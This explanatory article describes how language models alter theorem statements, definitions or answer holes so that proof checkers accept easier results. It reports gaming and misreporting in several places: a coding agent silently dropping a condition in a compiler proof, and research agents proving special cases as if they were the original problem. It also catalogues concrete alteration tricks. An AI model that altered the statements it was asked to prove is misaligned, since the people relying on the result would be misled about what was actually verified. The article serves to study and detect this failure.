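# Language models altering theorem statements they were asked to prove

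## What a proof checker checks and what it takes as given

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A person or a language model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the program either accepts the proof or reports where it fails. Most language models that write formal proofs use a language called Lean. Related tools, such as Dafny, check that software does what a written description requires. People value both kinds of tool because the check is automatic and nobody has to read the proof, which may be very long. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who runs the blog Xena, recalls in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that Anthropic asked him to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines.

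A proof checker verifies that a proof establishes the statement written above it, but does not check whether that is the statement somebody wanted proved. Language models sometimes change the statement, for instance by adding an assumption that makes it easier to prove, and then prove the changed version. The checker correctly accepts the result because the proof is valid for the statement as written.

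### A theorem in Lean

Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem exists_smaller (x : ℝ) (h : 0 < x) : ∃ y : ℝ, 0 < y ∧ y < x :=
  ⟨x / 2, half_pos h, half_lt_self h⟩
```

The theorem means that for every positive real number, there is a smaller positive real number. `exists_smaller` is only a label. The first pair of parentheses introduces a real number `x`, and the second introduces a hypothesis, labelled `h`, that `x` is greater than 0. Lean interprets a variable in this position as "for every `x`", so the theorem covers all real numbers that satisfy `h`. The conclusion comes after the colon and has its own quantifier, `∃`, which means "there exists". Everything before `:=` is the statement, and everything after it is the proof. The proof uses half of `x` as the smaller number and cites two facts from Lean's library, that half of a positive number is positive and that it is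 less than the number itself.

People rarely write longer proofs out like this. They use tactics, small programs that each carry out a step of the argument, and Lean assembles the output into a finished proof. Until the proof is complete, the word `sorry` can stand in for any missing piece. The official Lean textbook describes `sorry` as producing a proof of anything, so using it doesn't show that a statement is true. A convenient way to pose a problem is to write the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof and ask a model to replace it.

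### What the kernel does

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A type is a kind of thing, such as `ℝ`, the type of real numbers. Checking a proof is therefore like checking that something declared to be a real number really is one. The kernel, a small program at the core of Lean, makes this check. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a kernel, describes the decisive step, in which the kernel works out the type of the proof and compares it with the type the user declared. If the two agree once definitions are unfolded, the kernel accepts the proof.

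The kernel is small so that people can trust it without trusting anything else. A tactic may have bugs, and a language model may have written the whole file, but whatever they produce still has to pass the kernel. The kernel only checks a formal proof against a formal statement. The sentence in a textbook or an email that prompted the work is not an input, and improving the kernel would not change that. According to the Lean reference manual, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

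Lean is designed to process a theorem's statement completely before the proof, so that nobody changes the statement by accident while rewriting the proof. The theorem's meaning changes only if someone edits the statement itself or the definitions and notation it uses.

A model can also get a defective proof accepted by leaving a `sorry` in an earlier result or declaring a new axiom that assumes the hard part. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on. A proof without these defects uses at most three standard axioms, and a hidden `sorry` appears in the list as `sorryAx`. This report does not cover defective proofs. A proof of a changed statement can pass this check because it can be complete and use only the standard axioms.

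### Errors that block a proof and errors that let one through

Buzzard gives an example of how easily a formal statement goes wrong. The following line looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no two positive whole numbers raised to the same power, three or higher, add up to another whole number raised to that power:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

But in Lean the natural numbers `ℕ` include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well-formed, but no proof of it can compile. The version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, avoids this problem by ruling out only nontrivial solutions.

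This error is fairly safe, because anyone who works from the false version will fail to prove it and, with luck, find out why. But suppose somebody repairs the statement badly by adding the hypothesis `c < a`. Then `a^n` alone is larger than `c^n`, so `a^n + b^n` is too, and the theorem takes a line or two to prove. The new statement is true and the kernel accepts the proof, though the theorem can still be named `FermatsLastTheorem`.

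The second error produces a weaker statement, one that follows from the original but does not imply it. The extreme case is a set of hypotheses that contradict each other. In Lean, as in ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If `exists_smaller` assumed both `0 < x` and `x < 0`, its conclusion could be `1 = 0` and Lean would still accept the proof.

Weakening a theorem statement can matter more in some settings than in others. Mathlib contains a deliberately relaxed variant of Fermat's Last Theorem that permits solutions built from units, the elements that have a multiplicative inverse. The variant is equivalent to the original over the natural numbers, but it holds trivially over a field, where every nonzero element is a unit and so every nonzero solution is permitted.

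A successful proof is good evidence against only one of the two errors. In October 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that every such group appears on a certain list. Readers must understand about 5,600 lines of definitions to know what the formal statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence that no faulty definition left a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false and a proof should have been impossible. But a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list would have made the theorem easier to prove, and the proof would still have succeeded.

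### Three statements and two gaps

The *intended claim* is what the person asking wants proved, usually stated in ordinary mathematical language. The *given statement* is the formal version the model receives. The *submitted statement* is the one the model's accepted proof establishes.

*Misformalization*, an honest translation error made without regard to whether the result is easier to prove, creates a gap between the intended claim and the given statement. Buzzard's version of Fermat is an example. People make such errors, as the faulty problems in several benchmarks show, and so do models during *autoformalization*, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language. The errors are a problem for someone who wants the original theorem proved, but they are harmless for some purposes, such as training. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, trained on about 80 million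 formal problems that a language model had translated from roughly one million ordinary ones. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that a bad translation is still a valid formal problem, which the system can try to prove or disprove and learn from either way.

Any difference between the given statement and the submitted one comes from the model that writes the proof. *Statement alteration* is a change to the statement's meaning that makes it easier to get a proof accepted. Suppose a model receives `exists_smaller` with a `sorry` and returns it with the hypothesis changed to `1 < x`. The proof can then use 1 as the witness for every `x`. The proof is correct, but it proves a different theorem from the one requested.

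A model can alter the theorem statement only if the statement is part of what it writes. AlphaProof proposes one tactic at a time while the surrounding software holds the statement, and an attempt succeeds only when it has proved that statement. Many other provers write a whole proof at once, and if their output includes the theorem's statement, Lean checks the proof against that version, even if it differs from the original. Provers try to change the statement often enough that *GAR* (2025), a training method for provers, tracks the share of proofs in which this happens. Software can catch the change by comparing the submission with a trusted copy of the statement.

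A person may also describe a theorem only in words and have the model write both the formal statement and the proof. Both gaps can then occur at once, and there is no original formal statement to compare the model's with. A mistake in the model's statement may look exactly like a weakening made to ease the proof.

A mismatch can also occur without any pretence. OpenAI released a large set of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers a corollary. A reader who hears only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

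### Verified programs

In Dafny, the formal statement is a *specification*, a contract attached to a piece of code. A precondition, marked `requires`, is what callers must ensure before they run the code. A postcondition, marked `ensures`, is what the code guarantees when it finishes. Dafny uses an automatic solver to look for a proof, so the programmer usually adds hints instead of writing one out. The most important hint is the loop invariant, a condition that holds when a loop begins and again after every pass through it. The solver needs one because it cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run. If the solver finds no proof, either the code does not meet its specification or the hints are insufficient, and it can be hard to tell which.

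The official Dafny guide has a small example of a contract that demands too little. The method is supposed to compute an absolute value:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
  ensures 0 <= y
{
  y := 0;
}
```

It verifies, because 0 is never negative. A postcondition that also required the result to be `x` or `-x` would rule it out. A precondition can also let a wrong body verify, by restricting the inputs. In an exercise from the same guide, the method has a full set of postconditions for the absolute value, but its body is `y := x + 2`, and the reader has to find a precondition that makes it verify. The answer is `x == -1`, the only input for which adding 2 gives the absolute value. With `y := x + 1`, no whole number works, so the method verifies only under a precondition that no caller can meet.

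In Lean, it is easy to tell the statement from the proof, but a Dafny file mixes them. Loop invariants are part of the proof, and a model has to be free to write and change them. The `requires` and `ensures` lines are part of the statement, but they look much like the invariants and sit a few lines away from them.

### The verdict as a reward

An automatic check is also a cheap source of training signal. In reinforcement learning a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely in future. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe a common form of the score: 1 if the response passes Lean and 0 if it does not. The model produces a group of responses to each theorem, and training measures each one against the rest of its group:

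advantage = (own reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one response in eight passes, its advantage is about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If all eight fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. Training therefore strongly reinforces a single accepted proof on a hard problem. It does so just as strongly when the proof passed because the model had altered the theorem, unless the scoring program also checks the statement, as some do. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, label proofs of the wrong statement as invalid, along with code that does not compile. Their training run scores 1,024 candidate proofs at every step.

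Researchers also use repeated attempts when testing finished models. Because the checker rejects wrong proofs, they commonly let a model try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt passes. Kim and Yun allow 32 or 64 attempts, and one of their models solves 57.1% of miniF2F, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, with 32 attempts and 59.2% with 64. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a rare alteration will be counted as a solution. If a model altered a given theorem and got the result past the checker in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts were independent, the chance of this happening at least once would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%, in 32 attempts and about 73% in 64.

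## Changes to the statement itself

Suppose a model is asked to prove a statement S and returns an accepted proof of a different statement T. Whether the change matters depends on which statement implies the other.

### The implication test

If the altered statement T implies the original statement S, the change is harmless. For example, suppose a model is asked to prove S, that for every natural number n there is a prime above n, and instead proves T, Bertrand's postulate, that for every n ≥ 1 there is a prime p with n < p ≤ 2n. T gives S for every n ≥ 1, and the prime 2 covers n = 0, so a proof of T with a note about n = 0 is a complete proof of S.

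If S implies T but T does not imply S, then T is weaker than S, and proving T leaves S open. Any proof of S becomes a proof of T once the step from S to T is added, so T can be harder to prove than S only by the length of that step, and it may be far easier.

The two statements can also be incomparable, with neither implying the other. Suppose a model is asked to prove S and instead proves that for every n from 1 to 99 there is a prime p with n < p ≤ 2n. This is stronger than S in one way, because p must be at most 2n, and weaker in another, because n stops at 99. The proof is a list of nine primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 13, 23, 43, 83, 163). Each is less than twice the one before it, so the first prime on the list above n is at most 2n. The list doesn't help prove S. Swapping the hypothesis and the conclusion usually gives an incomparable statement too. For example, "every prime above 2 is odd" becomes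 "every odd number above 2 is prime", which is false.

In ordinary logic a true statement follows from anything, so any two theorems imply each other. One can derive Fermat's Last Theorem from 1 + 1 = 2 by ignoring the premise and proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Testing whether T implies S is therefore useful only if the argument from T to S is much shorter than a proof of S from scratch. In Lean, anyone who thinks a change is harmless can write that argument as a separate theorem, with hypothesis T and conclusion S, and have the kernel check it.

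A weaker statement is also not always easier to prove by a given method. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a proof, about 7,800 lines long, that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote it in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The model's first draft of the main theorem left out a "for every" quantifier over the code that runs next, which made the theorem weaker. The proof is by induction, so it assumes the theorem for the parts of a program in order to prove it for the whole, and the weaker theorem was not a strong enough assumption. The model added the quantifier after the author pointed out the omission.

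### Hypotheses and conclusions

Most theorems have the form "if A, then C". Strengthening C makes the theorem stronger, but strengthening A makes it weaker because the theorem then covers fewer cases. Adding a hypothesis therefore weakens a theorem, and removing or relaxing one strengthens it. When a model changes `0 < x` to `1 < x` in `exists_smaller`, it strengthens the hypothesis and weakens the theorem.

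Informal descriptions often blur this. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems stated in Lean, includes Erdős Problem 728. In the original Lean version, the question was whether for all positive ε and C there are natural numbers a, b and n such that

- a and b are both greater than εn,
- a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, and
- a + b > n + C log n.

For ε below 1 this is easy. If a = n, then a!·b! and n!·(a + b − n)! both equal n!·b!, and b can be as large as necessary. The corrected version adds an upper bound that the informal source had left out, a + b < n + C′ log n, where C′ is any number greater than C, so b can no longer be arbitrarily large.

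*Formal Conjectures* describes the missing bound as a hypothesis, but in the Lean code it is part of the conclusion, as one more condition that a, b and n have to meet. Adding it therefore makes the problem harder, whereas an extra hypothesis would have made it easier. The same correction also weakens the statement by limiting it to sufficiently small ε. The bound was left out of the source by mistake.

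### One theorem, several edits

The theorem about primes looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem exists_prime_above (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n < p ∧ p.Prime
```

The usual proof is Euclid's. The number n! + 1 has some prime factor p. If p were at most n, it would divide n! as well, and so it would divide 1, which is impossible. So p is greater than n.

The table shows several weaker statements that could appear under the same name, each with a proof that does not need Euclid's idea.

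| Edit | Statement after the edit | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Added hypothesis | For every n, if n < 10, there is a prime above n | Take 11 |
| Restricted domain | For every n of type `Fin 10`, there is a prime above n | Take 11 |
| Special case | There is a prime above 10 | Take 11 |
| "For every" turned into "there exists" | There is an n with a prime above it | Take n = 0 and the prime 2 |
| Dropped conjunct `n < p` | For every n there is a prime | Take 2 |
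| Dropped conjunct `p.Prime` | For every n there is a number above n | Take n + 1 |
| Loosened bound | For every n there is a prime p with n < p(n + 1) | Take 2 |

A conjunct is one of the conditions joined by "and", which Lean writes as `∧`. `Fin 10` is Lean's type of the numbers from 0 to 9, so restricting the domain has the same effect here as adding the hypothesis `n < 10`. The restriction is harder to notice because it doesn't lengthen the list of hypotheses. In the extreme case, an added hypothesis contradicts the others.

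Some edits that look like these are harmless. A version restricted to even n still implies the original, because either n or n + 1 is even, and a prime above n + 1 is also above n. Loosening `n < p` to `n < p²` is also harmless, because applying the new theorem to n² gives n² < p², and so n < p. The type of edit alone doesn't show whether the new theorem is weaker, so someone has to try to derive the original from it.

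Loosened bounds matter most in theorems whose main content is the bound. Bertrand's postulate, which guarantees a prime greater than n and at most 2n for every positive integer n, takes substantial work to prove. If the upper limit is changed to nⁿ + 1, Euclid's argument is enough, because the prime it finds is at most n! + 1. The altered theorem still guarantees a prime in a definite range above every n, so a reader who only roughly remembers Bertrand's postulate could easily accept it.

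### Reordered quantifiers

A model can also weaken a theorem without adding or removing a single symbol of its content. A function f is bounded if one number C is at least as large as |f(x)| for every x. Here is that statement in Lean, followed by a version with the two quantifiers in the opposite order:

```
∃ C : ℝ, ∀ x : ℝ, |f x| ≤ C
∀ x : ℝ, ∃ C : ℝ, |f x| ≤ C
```

When `∃ C` comes before `∀ x`, the same C has to work for every x, but when `∀ x` comes first, C can depend on x. The second version is true of every function, since the proof can take C = |f(x)|. For example, f(x) = x is not bounded, but it satisfies the second version with C = |x|.

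Moving "there exists" from before a "for every" to after it weakens a statement or leaves its strength unchanged. Moving it the other way tends to strengthen the statement, often so much that it becomes false. For example, swapping the quantifiers in the theorem "for every natural number, there exists a larger prime" produces the false statement that a single prime is larger than every natural number.

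A change in the order of quantifiers is easy to miss because ordinary mathematical English can leave the order ambiguous. "|f(x)| ≤ C for every x, for some constant C" could mean that one C works for every x or that each x has its own C, and readers infer from the word "constant" that C does not depend on x. Many theorems in analysis are estimates with several variables and a constant, and often the hard part is proving that the constant does not depend on one particular variable. A formal version with that variable's quantifier in the wrong place may no longer require this proof.

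### Dropped conditions in real proofs

In the compiler project, Paraskevopoulou found that the model had dropped a conjunct from a statement it could not prove. The statement concerned programs that never finish. The proof gives every program a supply of fuel that goes down with each step, and a program that runs out of fuel stops with an "out of time" result. A program that never finishes runs out however much fuel it gets. The statement was meant to establish that if the source program runs out with fuel f, the compiled program runs out with some amount of fuel g, where g ≥ f. If the source program never finishes, f can be arbitrarily large, so the compiled program never finishes either.

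The compiled program can take fewer steps than the source program, and this blocked the proof. The model deleted the condition g ≥ f and used g = 0, without reporting the difficulty. Every program runs out of time if it has no fuel, so the altered statement would hold for any compiler, even one that translates programs incorrectly. This is the same kind of edit as deleting `n < p` from the theorem about primes and answering 2 every time.

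Something similar happened with a research question written in ordinary mathematical language. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten questions that they had answered but not yet published. One asked for a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between states, whose long-run distribution is given by certain "interpolation" polynomials. The chain also had to be nontrivial, defined in the question to mean that its transition probabilities should not be described using those polynomials.

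Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, reviewed the question authors' comments on the models' answers. In one answer, the model used the Metropolis–Hastings method, a standard way to produce a Markov chain for almost any distribution. The method calculates the transition probabilities from the desired distribution, which the nontriviality condition rules out, so the model had in effect dropped that condition. In other runs, it replaced the interpolation polynomials with their ordinary counterparts, for which the answer was already known, and so did not answer the question posed.

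Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this "silent problem reformulation" but do not estimate how common it is. They audited eight new proofs with two tools they built to detect invented citations and unjustified premises, but neither tool can detect a changed problem.

### Problem modification in QED

QED is an open-source system in which several language-model agents plan, write and check proofs of open research problems. The proofs are in ordinary mathematical language, so no kernel checks them. The paper *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, first posted in April 2026) lists seven ways in which models failed while the team was developing the system with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. One is "problem modification", in which models sometimes changed a quantifier, strengthened an assumption, weakened the conclusion, restricted the domain, or proved only a special case and presented it as the original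 theorem. The resulting proof could be correct but answer the wrong problem. The team regards this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the check on its work without doing the task.

An and colleagues do not count how often this happened, but they added a check for it at the start of verification. A separate agent is given the original problem and the finished proof, but not the prover's reasoning, and compares the problem word by word with the claim the proof establishes. Any discrepancy is an automatic failure. The system checks the individual steps only if the proof passes this comparison and four other structural checks.

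This rule is stricter than the implication test because it also rejects harmless changes, such as stating a theorem about primes only for even n. But it spares the verifier from working out whether the altered claim implies the original, which in research mathematics may itself be a hard problem. A prover that has proved something stronger can always add a sentence deriving the original statement.

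There is some evidence that QED's verification as a whole works. In one configuration, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and mathematicians in the relevant fields agreed with all 17 acceptances. That is a small sample: if each acceptance had an independent 16% chance of being wrong, all 17 would still be right about one time in twenty. The results also do not show how much the comparison with the original problem contributes. The team tried removing several other parts of the system but not this one, and did not report how many of the 197 rejected proofs had failed the comparison.

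In *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote proofs and another criticized them. The mathematicians who had supplied the problems reviewed 21 outputs. Two were correct solutions to easier versions of the problem, five were complete solutions to the problem as posed, and two more were promising. In this small sample, easier versions made up a substantial share of the outputs that solved anything.

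Schmitt and colleagues describe the two cases as misinterpretations. They point out that the critic is unlikely to catch such an error, since it interprets the problem the same way as the author does. QED's comparison might not catch it either, because the wording still matches if the model copies the problem exactly but takes one of its terms in an unusual sense.

Counts like this don't show how often models alter statements, because a model might solve the wrong problem for other reasons. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Google DeepMind system on 700 open problems from a website devoted to Paul Erdős's conjectures. Experts judged 63 of the system's answers technically correct, but only 13 of those addressed the problem Erdős had in mind. Most of the other 50 missed it because nobody had told the system which definitions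 and conventions the website uses.

### Why the change is hard to see

A proof in ordinary language can weaken the requested theorem in two places. The stated theorem may differ from the one requested, or it may match while the argument proves something weaker. A reader has to follow the whole argument to rule out the second case, and two of the proofs that QED produced were 15 and 20 pages long.

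Length can also hide how little a proof achieves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) had expert referees grade 39 solutions by four AI systems to new research problems. The referees rejected one solution to a geometry problem because it proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. The editors called the submission unusual and verbose, and said it proved many trivialities. Another system also failed to solve the problem, but it stated very clearly that it had not proved the main result, and the referees could credit it with real partial progress.

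*MathAdv* (2026), a study of how theorem provers fail, describes models that follow a reasonable approach but prove only a weaker statement than the one required. Lean rejects such a proof because it leaves a claim unresolved at the end. Any weakening in a Lean proof that compiles must therefore be in the statement or in the definitions it uses.

A change to a theorem statement is easy to miss. The edit may be one symbol in a file of several thousand lines, and the theorem keeps its name, so other files can go on citing it. Some of the hypotheses may not appear next to the theorem, because Lean lets an author declare variables and assumptions earlier in the file and apply them to the theorems that follow. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Rute (2025) described placing inconsistent variables before a theorem as a simple way to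 make a proof look believable when it isn't. He added that such tricks had been rare up to then. Timothy Chow, replying to Rute, thought that even with a cooperative author, the average referee would find it very hard to make sure that a Lean theorem matches the one in a paper.

An altered statement can still need a long proof, because the alteration may remove only the hardest part of the problem. Such a proof is less likely to raise suspicion than a one-line proof of a famous theorem, which most people would question. The compiler proof ran to thousands of lines, nearly all of them about things the model had not weakened. Paraskevopoulou discovered the missing condition on the fuel only when it came to proving the top-level theorem.

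A lemma is a result used as a step towards another, and if a model weakens one too far, the proof that relies on it will usually fail. If that proof succeeds anyway, the weaker lemma was good enough. So a reader checking whether a model has proved the right theorem can ignore the statements of the lemmas and read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. No later proof relies on the final theorem, so weakening it won't cause a compile error, and someone has to compare it with the theorem they asked for.

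## Changed definitions under unchanged wording

A formal statement consists largely of names, and its meaning depends on how Lean defines them. Changing one of those definitions changes the theorem, even though its text stays the same.

### From a theorem down to its definitions

A list of problems on the website of the American Institute of Mathematics includes the Riemann hypothesis, stated in Lean:

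```
theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry
```

All the mathematics in this line comes from the definition of `RiemannHypothesis`. Mathlib defines it as the claim that if ζ(s) = 0 for a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function ζ is defined separately as `riemannZeta`, which depends on the definitions of integrals and complex numbers, and those depend on further definitions.

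If someone redefines `riemannZeta` as the function that equals 1 everywhere, it has no zeros, so a claim about all its zeros holds trivially and can be proved in a line or two. The theorem still reads `RiemannHypothesis`, and the definition of `RiemannHypothesis` is also unchanged. To find the change, a reader would have to look up `RiemannHypothesis` and then the definition of `riemannZeta` that it uses.

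This particular swap would be hard to carry out, because Mathlib contains many theorems about the zeta function and their proofs would stop compiling. A definition that someone wrote for a single problem usually has no such theorems around it. Here is the theorem about primes again, this time with its own definition of a prime:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := 2 ≤ p ∧ ∀ d, d ∣ p → d = 1 ∨ d = p

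theorem exists_prime_above (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n < p ∧ IsPrime p
```

The definition of a prime p requires that p is at least 2 and that every divisor of p is 1 or p. If a model changes `∀ d` to `∃ d`, the second condition needs only one suitable d, and d = 1 always works. Every number from 2 upwards then counts as prime, so the model can prove the theorem by using n + 2 as the prime.

Loosening a definition makes a theorem easier to prove only if the proof must show that something satisfies the definition. Loosening the definition of "prime" to include 4, for example, makes "Every prime above 2 is odd" false. To make that theorem trivial, a model would have to narrow the definition until nothing satisfies it.

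Some replacements are harmless because the new definition is equivalent to the original. A Lean tutorial from Lovett Software points out that mathematicians can use three equivalent definitions of a concept in one talk, whereas in Lean a concept has a single definition. Anyone who swaps in an equivalent definition can prove the equivalence as a separate theorem, as they can for a changed statement.

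A faulty definition can make a theorem trivial by accident. Tsoukalas (2024) announced *PutnamBench*, a benchmark of formal problems from the Putnam Competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in the US and Canada. Eric Wieser replied that one problem defined the areas of its triangles as zero. The problem asks for a proof that if a certain weighted sum of triangle areas is never negative for points in the plane, it is never negative for points in space. The benchmark expressed the area of a triangle as its volume, which works in the plane, but a triangle in three-dimensional space has zero volume, so the conclusion became 0 ≥ 0. In March 2025 Joseph Myers wrote in the same discussion that the problem by then used a different measure, which still didn't match any standard notion of area.

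### How a name gets a different meaning

The most direct way to change a theorem's meaning while keeping its wording is to edit a definition it uses. Many problems include their own definitions because Mathlib lacks the concept, and a model that returns the whole file can change them. A changed definition can also come from a library. The documentation of *Comparator*, a program for judging untrusted Lean proofs, advises users to download a precompiled copy of Mathlib only if they trust that nobody has put different definitions in it.

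A model can also add a local definition that takes precedence over the library's, without editing the library. Lean sorts names into namespaces so that two projects can each define a "graph" without a clash. Inside a namespace called `Project`, the short name `RiemannHypothesis` refers to `Project.RiemannHypothesis` if that exists, and otherwise to Mathlib's definition. Every theorem in Mathlib still compiles after such an addition, so Lean reports no error. A reader can check which definition Lean is using by hovering over the name in an editor. *AIProver* (2026), a system that translates research mathematics into Lean, similarly instructs its model to look up how the library defines each property and to use the library's name only if that definition matches the property in the text.

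The surrounding code can also change how Lean interprets a statement, even when every definition in the statement is intact. Users can add notation and define what symbols such as `+` and `≤` mean for a new kind of object. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean interprets a theorem according to the syntax and conventions in force in the current file and everything it imports. One of the stronger checks it recommends is meaningful only if nobody has changed the theorem's interpretation in this way. Wieser found an accidental case, in which a default Lean setting had silently inserted nonsensical quantifiers into a handful of PutnamBench statements.

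A comparison with a trusted copy must cover the definitions as well as the theorem, so Comparator checks every declaration that the statement uses.

### Definition holes

Some problems require the model to write a definition. The task may be to find all functions with some property, find the smallest number that satisfies a condition, or decide whether a conjecture is true. Such problems are common in competitions. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) count 340 of them among the 660 problems in PutnamBench. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) notes that all five non-geometry problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad were of this kind.

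In Lean, the person posing the problem can leave the answer blank as a *definition hole*. This example is from Comparator's documentation:

```
def large : Nat := sorry

theorem large_lt : 37 < large := sorry
```

The solver replaces the first `sorry` with a number, such as 38, and the second with a proof that the number is greater than 37. Any larger number would do equally well. The documentation then shows how a hole can go wrong:

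```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := sorry

theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ ChallengeSolution := sorry
```

`Prop` is the type of statements, and `↔` means "if and only if". The person posing this challenge wants the solver to fill the hole with `True` or `False`, so that the theorem amounts to a proof or a refutation of the Riemann hypothesis. But a solver can write this instead:

```
def ChallengeSolution : Prop := RiemannHypothesis
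```

The theorem now states that the Riemann hypothesis holds if and only if the Riemann hypothesis holds, which is proved in one step by reflexivity, the rule that everything is equivalent to itself. The submitted statement is trivial, even though the solver filled in the blanks it was given and changed nothing else.

Type checking cannot exclude this answer, because `RiemannHypothesis` has type `Prop`, just like `True` and `False`. Adding conditions to the theorem doesn't help either, because in Lean's standard logic every statement equals `True` or `False`, so `RiemannHypothesis` meets any condition that both of them meet. A solver could prove that its answer equals one of the two without knowing which.

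Lean treats a hole followed by a theorem as a claim that a suitable answer exists. Such a claim can be obviously true, as with "There is a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis." The difficulty lies entirely in the form the answer must take, but Lean's logic deals with what expressions mean, not how they look.

In the PutnamBench discussion, Adam Topaz suggested fixing this by making the hole a Boolean, a type with only the values true and false. He then realized that classical logic lets a solver define a Boolean that is true exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is, and he posted the short Lean proof that results. Mario Carneiro replied that the restriction has to come from outside the logic, by requiring the solver to write `True` or `False` itself rather than an expression equal to one of them. A simple program can check this by reading the expression.

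A yes-or-no question can also be posed without a hole for the prover to fill in. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that receives a fixed statement and may prove either the statement or its negation. This serves the same purpose as the hole was meant to, without a blank that the prover could misuse.

### What counts as an answer

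No such repair exists for "find all" questions in general. *Formal Conjectures*, which marks the unknown answer to an open problem with a placeholder, warns that a solver asked which numbers n have a property P can answer "the set of numbers with property P". Liu and colleagues found a model doing this on an Olympiad problem. The task was to find every function f from the positive integers to themselves such that, for all x and y, the lengths x, f(y) and f(y + f(x) − 1) are the sides of a triangle. The only such function is f(x) = x. The model defined the answer as the set of all functions with this property, copying the three triangle inequalities into the definition, and finished the proof by reflexivity.

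People usually say that the answer should be in "closed form", which roughly means an explicit expression in familiar terms. The term has no agreed formal definition. One difficulty is that closed form is a property of an expression, not its value. A teacher who asked for the value of the integral of 1/(1 + x²) from 0 to 1 would accept "π/4" but reject the integral itself as an answer. Both expressions denote the same number, so any theorem about that number holds whichever expression is used.

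A rule would therefore have to specify which symbols an answer may contain, and the right list depends on the question. If the answer is a whole number, the rule can require plain digits. In a forum discussion among Testa, Miller and Myers (2022), Damiano Testa ruled out even `9+0` and `3 ^ 2`. Requiring plain digits would exclude π/4, and a rule that allowed π but banned integrals would fail on a question whose natural answer contains an integral. Tsoukalas wrote that the boundary can vary quite a lot with the problem and the type of answer, and that the benchmark included no attempt to define it.

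Lean users were already familiar with this question in 2019 (Commelin and Selsam, 2019). Johan Commelin wanted formal competition problems to keep the "find the solution" part but didn't know how to formalize what that meant. Daniel Selsam agreed that such problems are imprecise, and suggested that having the common sense to recognize an acceptable answer could be part of the challenge. This would be reasonable if a person graded every solution, but an automatic checker has no common sense.

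Current tools leave someone else to judge whether an answer is acceptable. The documentation of Axiom Math's *verify_proof*, a service that checks a proof against a given statement, warns that the answer to a "find the answer" problem can take any value and that the tool does not check its form. It calls the meaning of "closed-form solution" ambiguous, and perhaps a philosophical question that cannot be settled in Lean, and refers readers to the Lean community's forum. With Comparator, every solution to a problem with a definition hole must go to an additional verifier, who may be a human. Myers proposed a similar rule in 2022, with human review for any term the solver supplies that isn't a proof. *Compfiles*, a catalogue of competition problems in Lean, makes this review easy by printing each answer separately. For one Olympiad problem, the reviewer sees only that the answer is the function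 1/x, which takes a few seconds to judge.

Review is unnecessary if the theorems accompanying a definition hole allow only acceptable answers. In Morrison's *def-hole minimal example*, the hole is a number, `foo`, and the theorem to prove is `foo = 37`, so whatever the solver writes has to equal 37. The example comes from *Lean Eval*, a benchmark that allows definition holes and counts a problem as solved whenever Comparator accepts the submission. Because there is no second verifier, its problem writers have to make sure that the theorems rule out every worthless answer. They can do this when the solver has to construct an object with specified properties, but not when the solver has to say what a known quantity equals.

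### Easy Mode and Hard Mode

Most benchmarks avoid the difficulty by including the answer in the statement. The model receives "the integral equals π/4" and only has to prove it. Liu and colleagues call this Easy Mode, and they call the version where the model must also find the answer Hard Mode. Easy Mode avoids the problem because the model has no answer to fill in, but it also gives the model an answer that a human contestant would have to work out.

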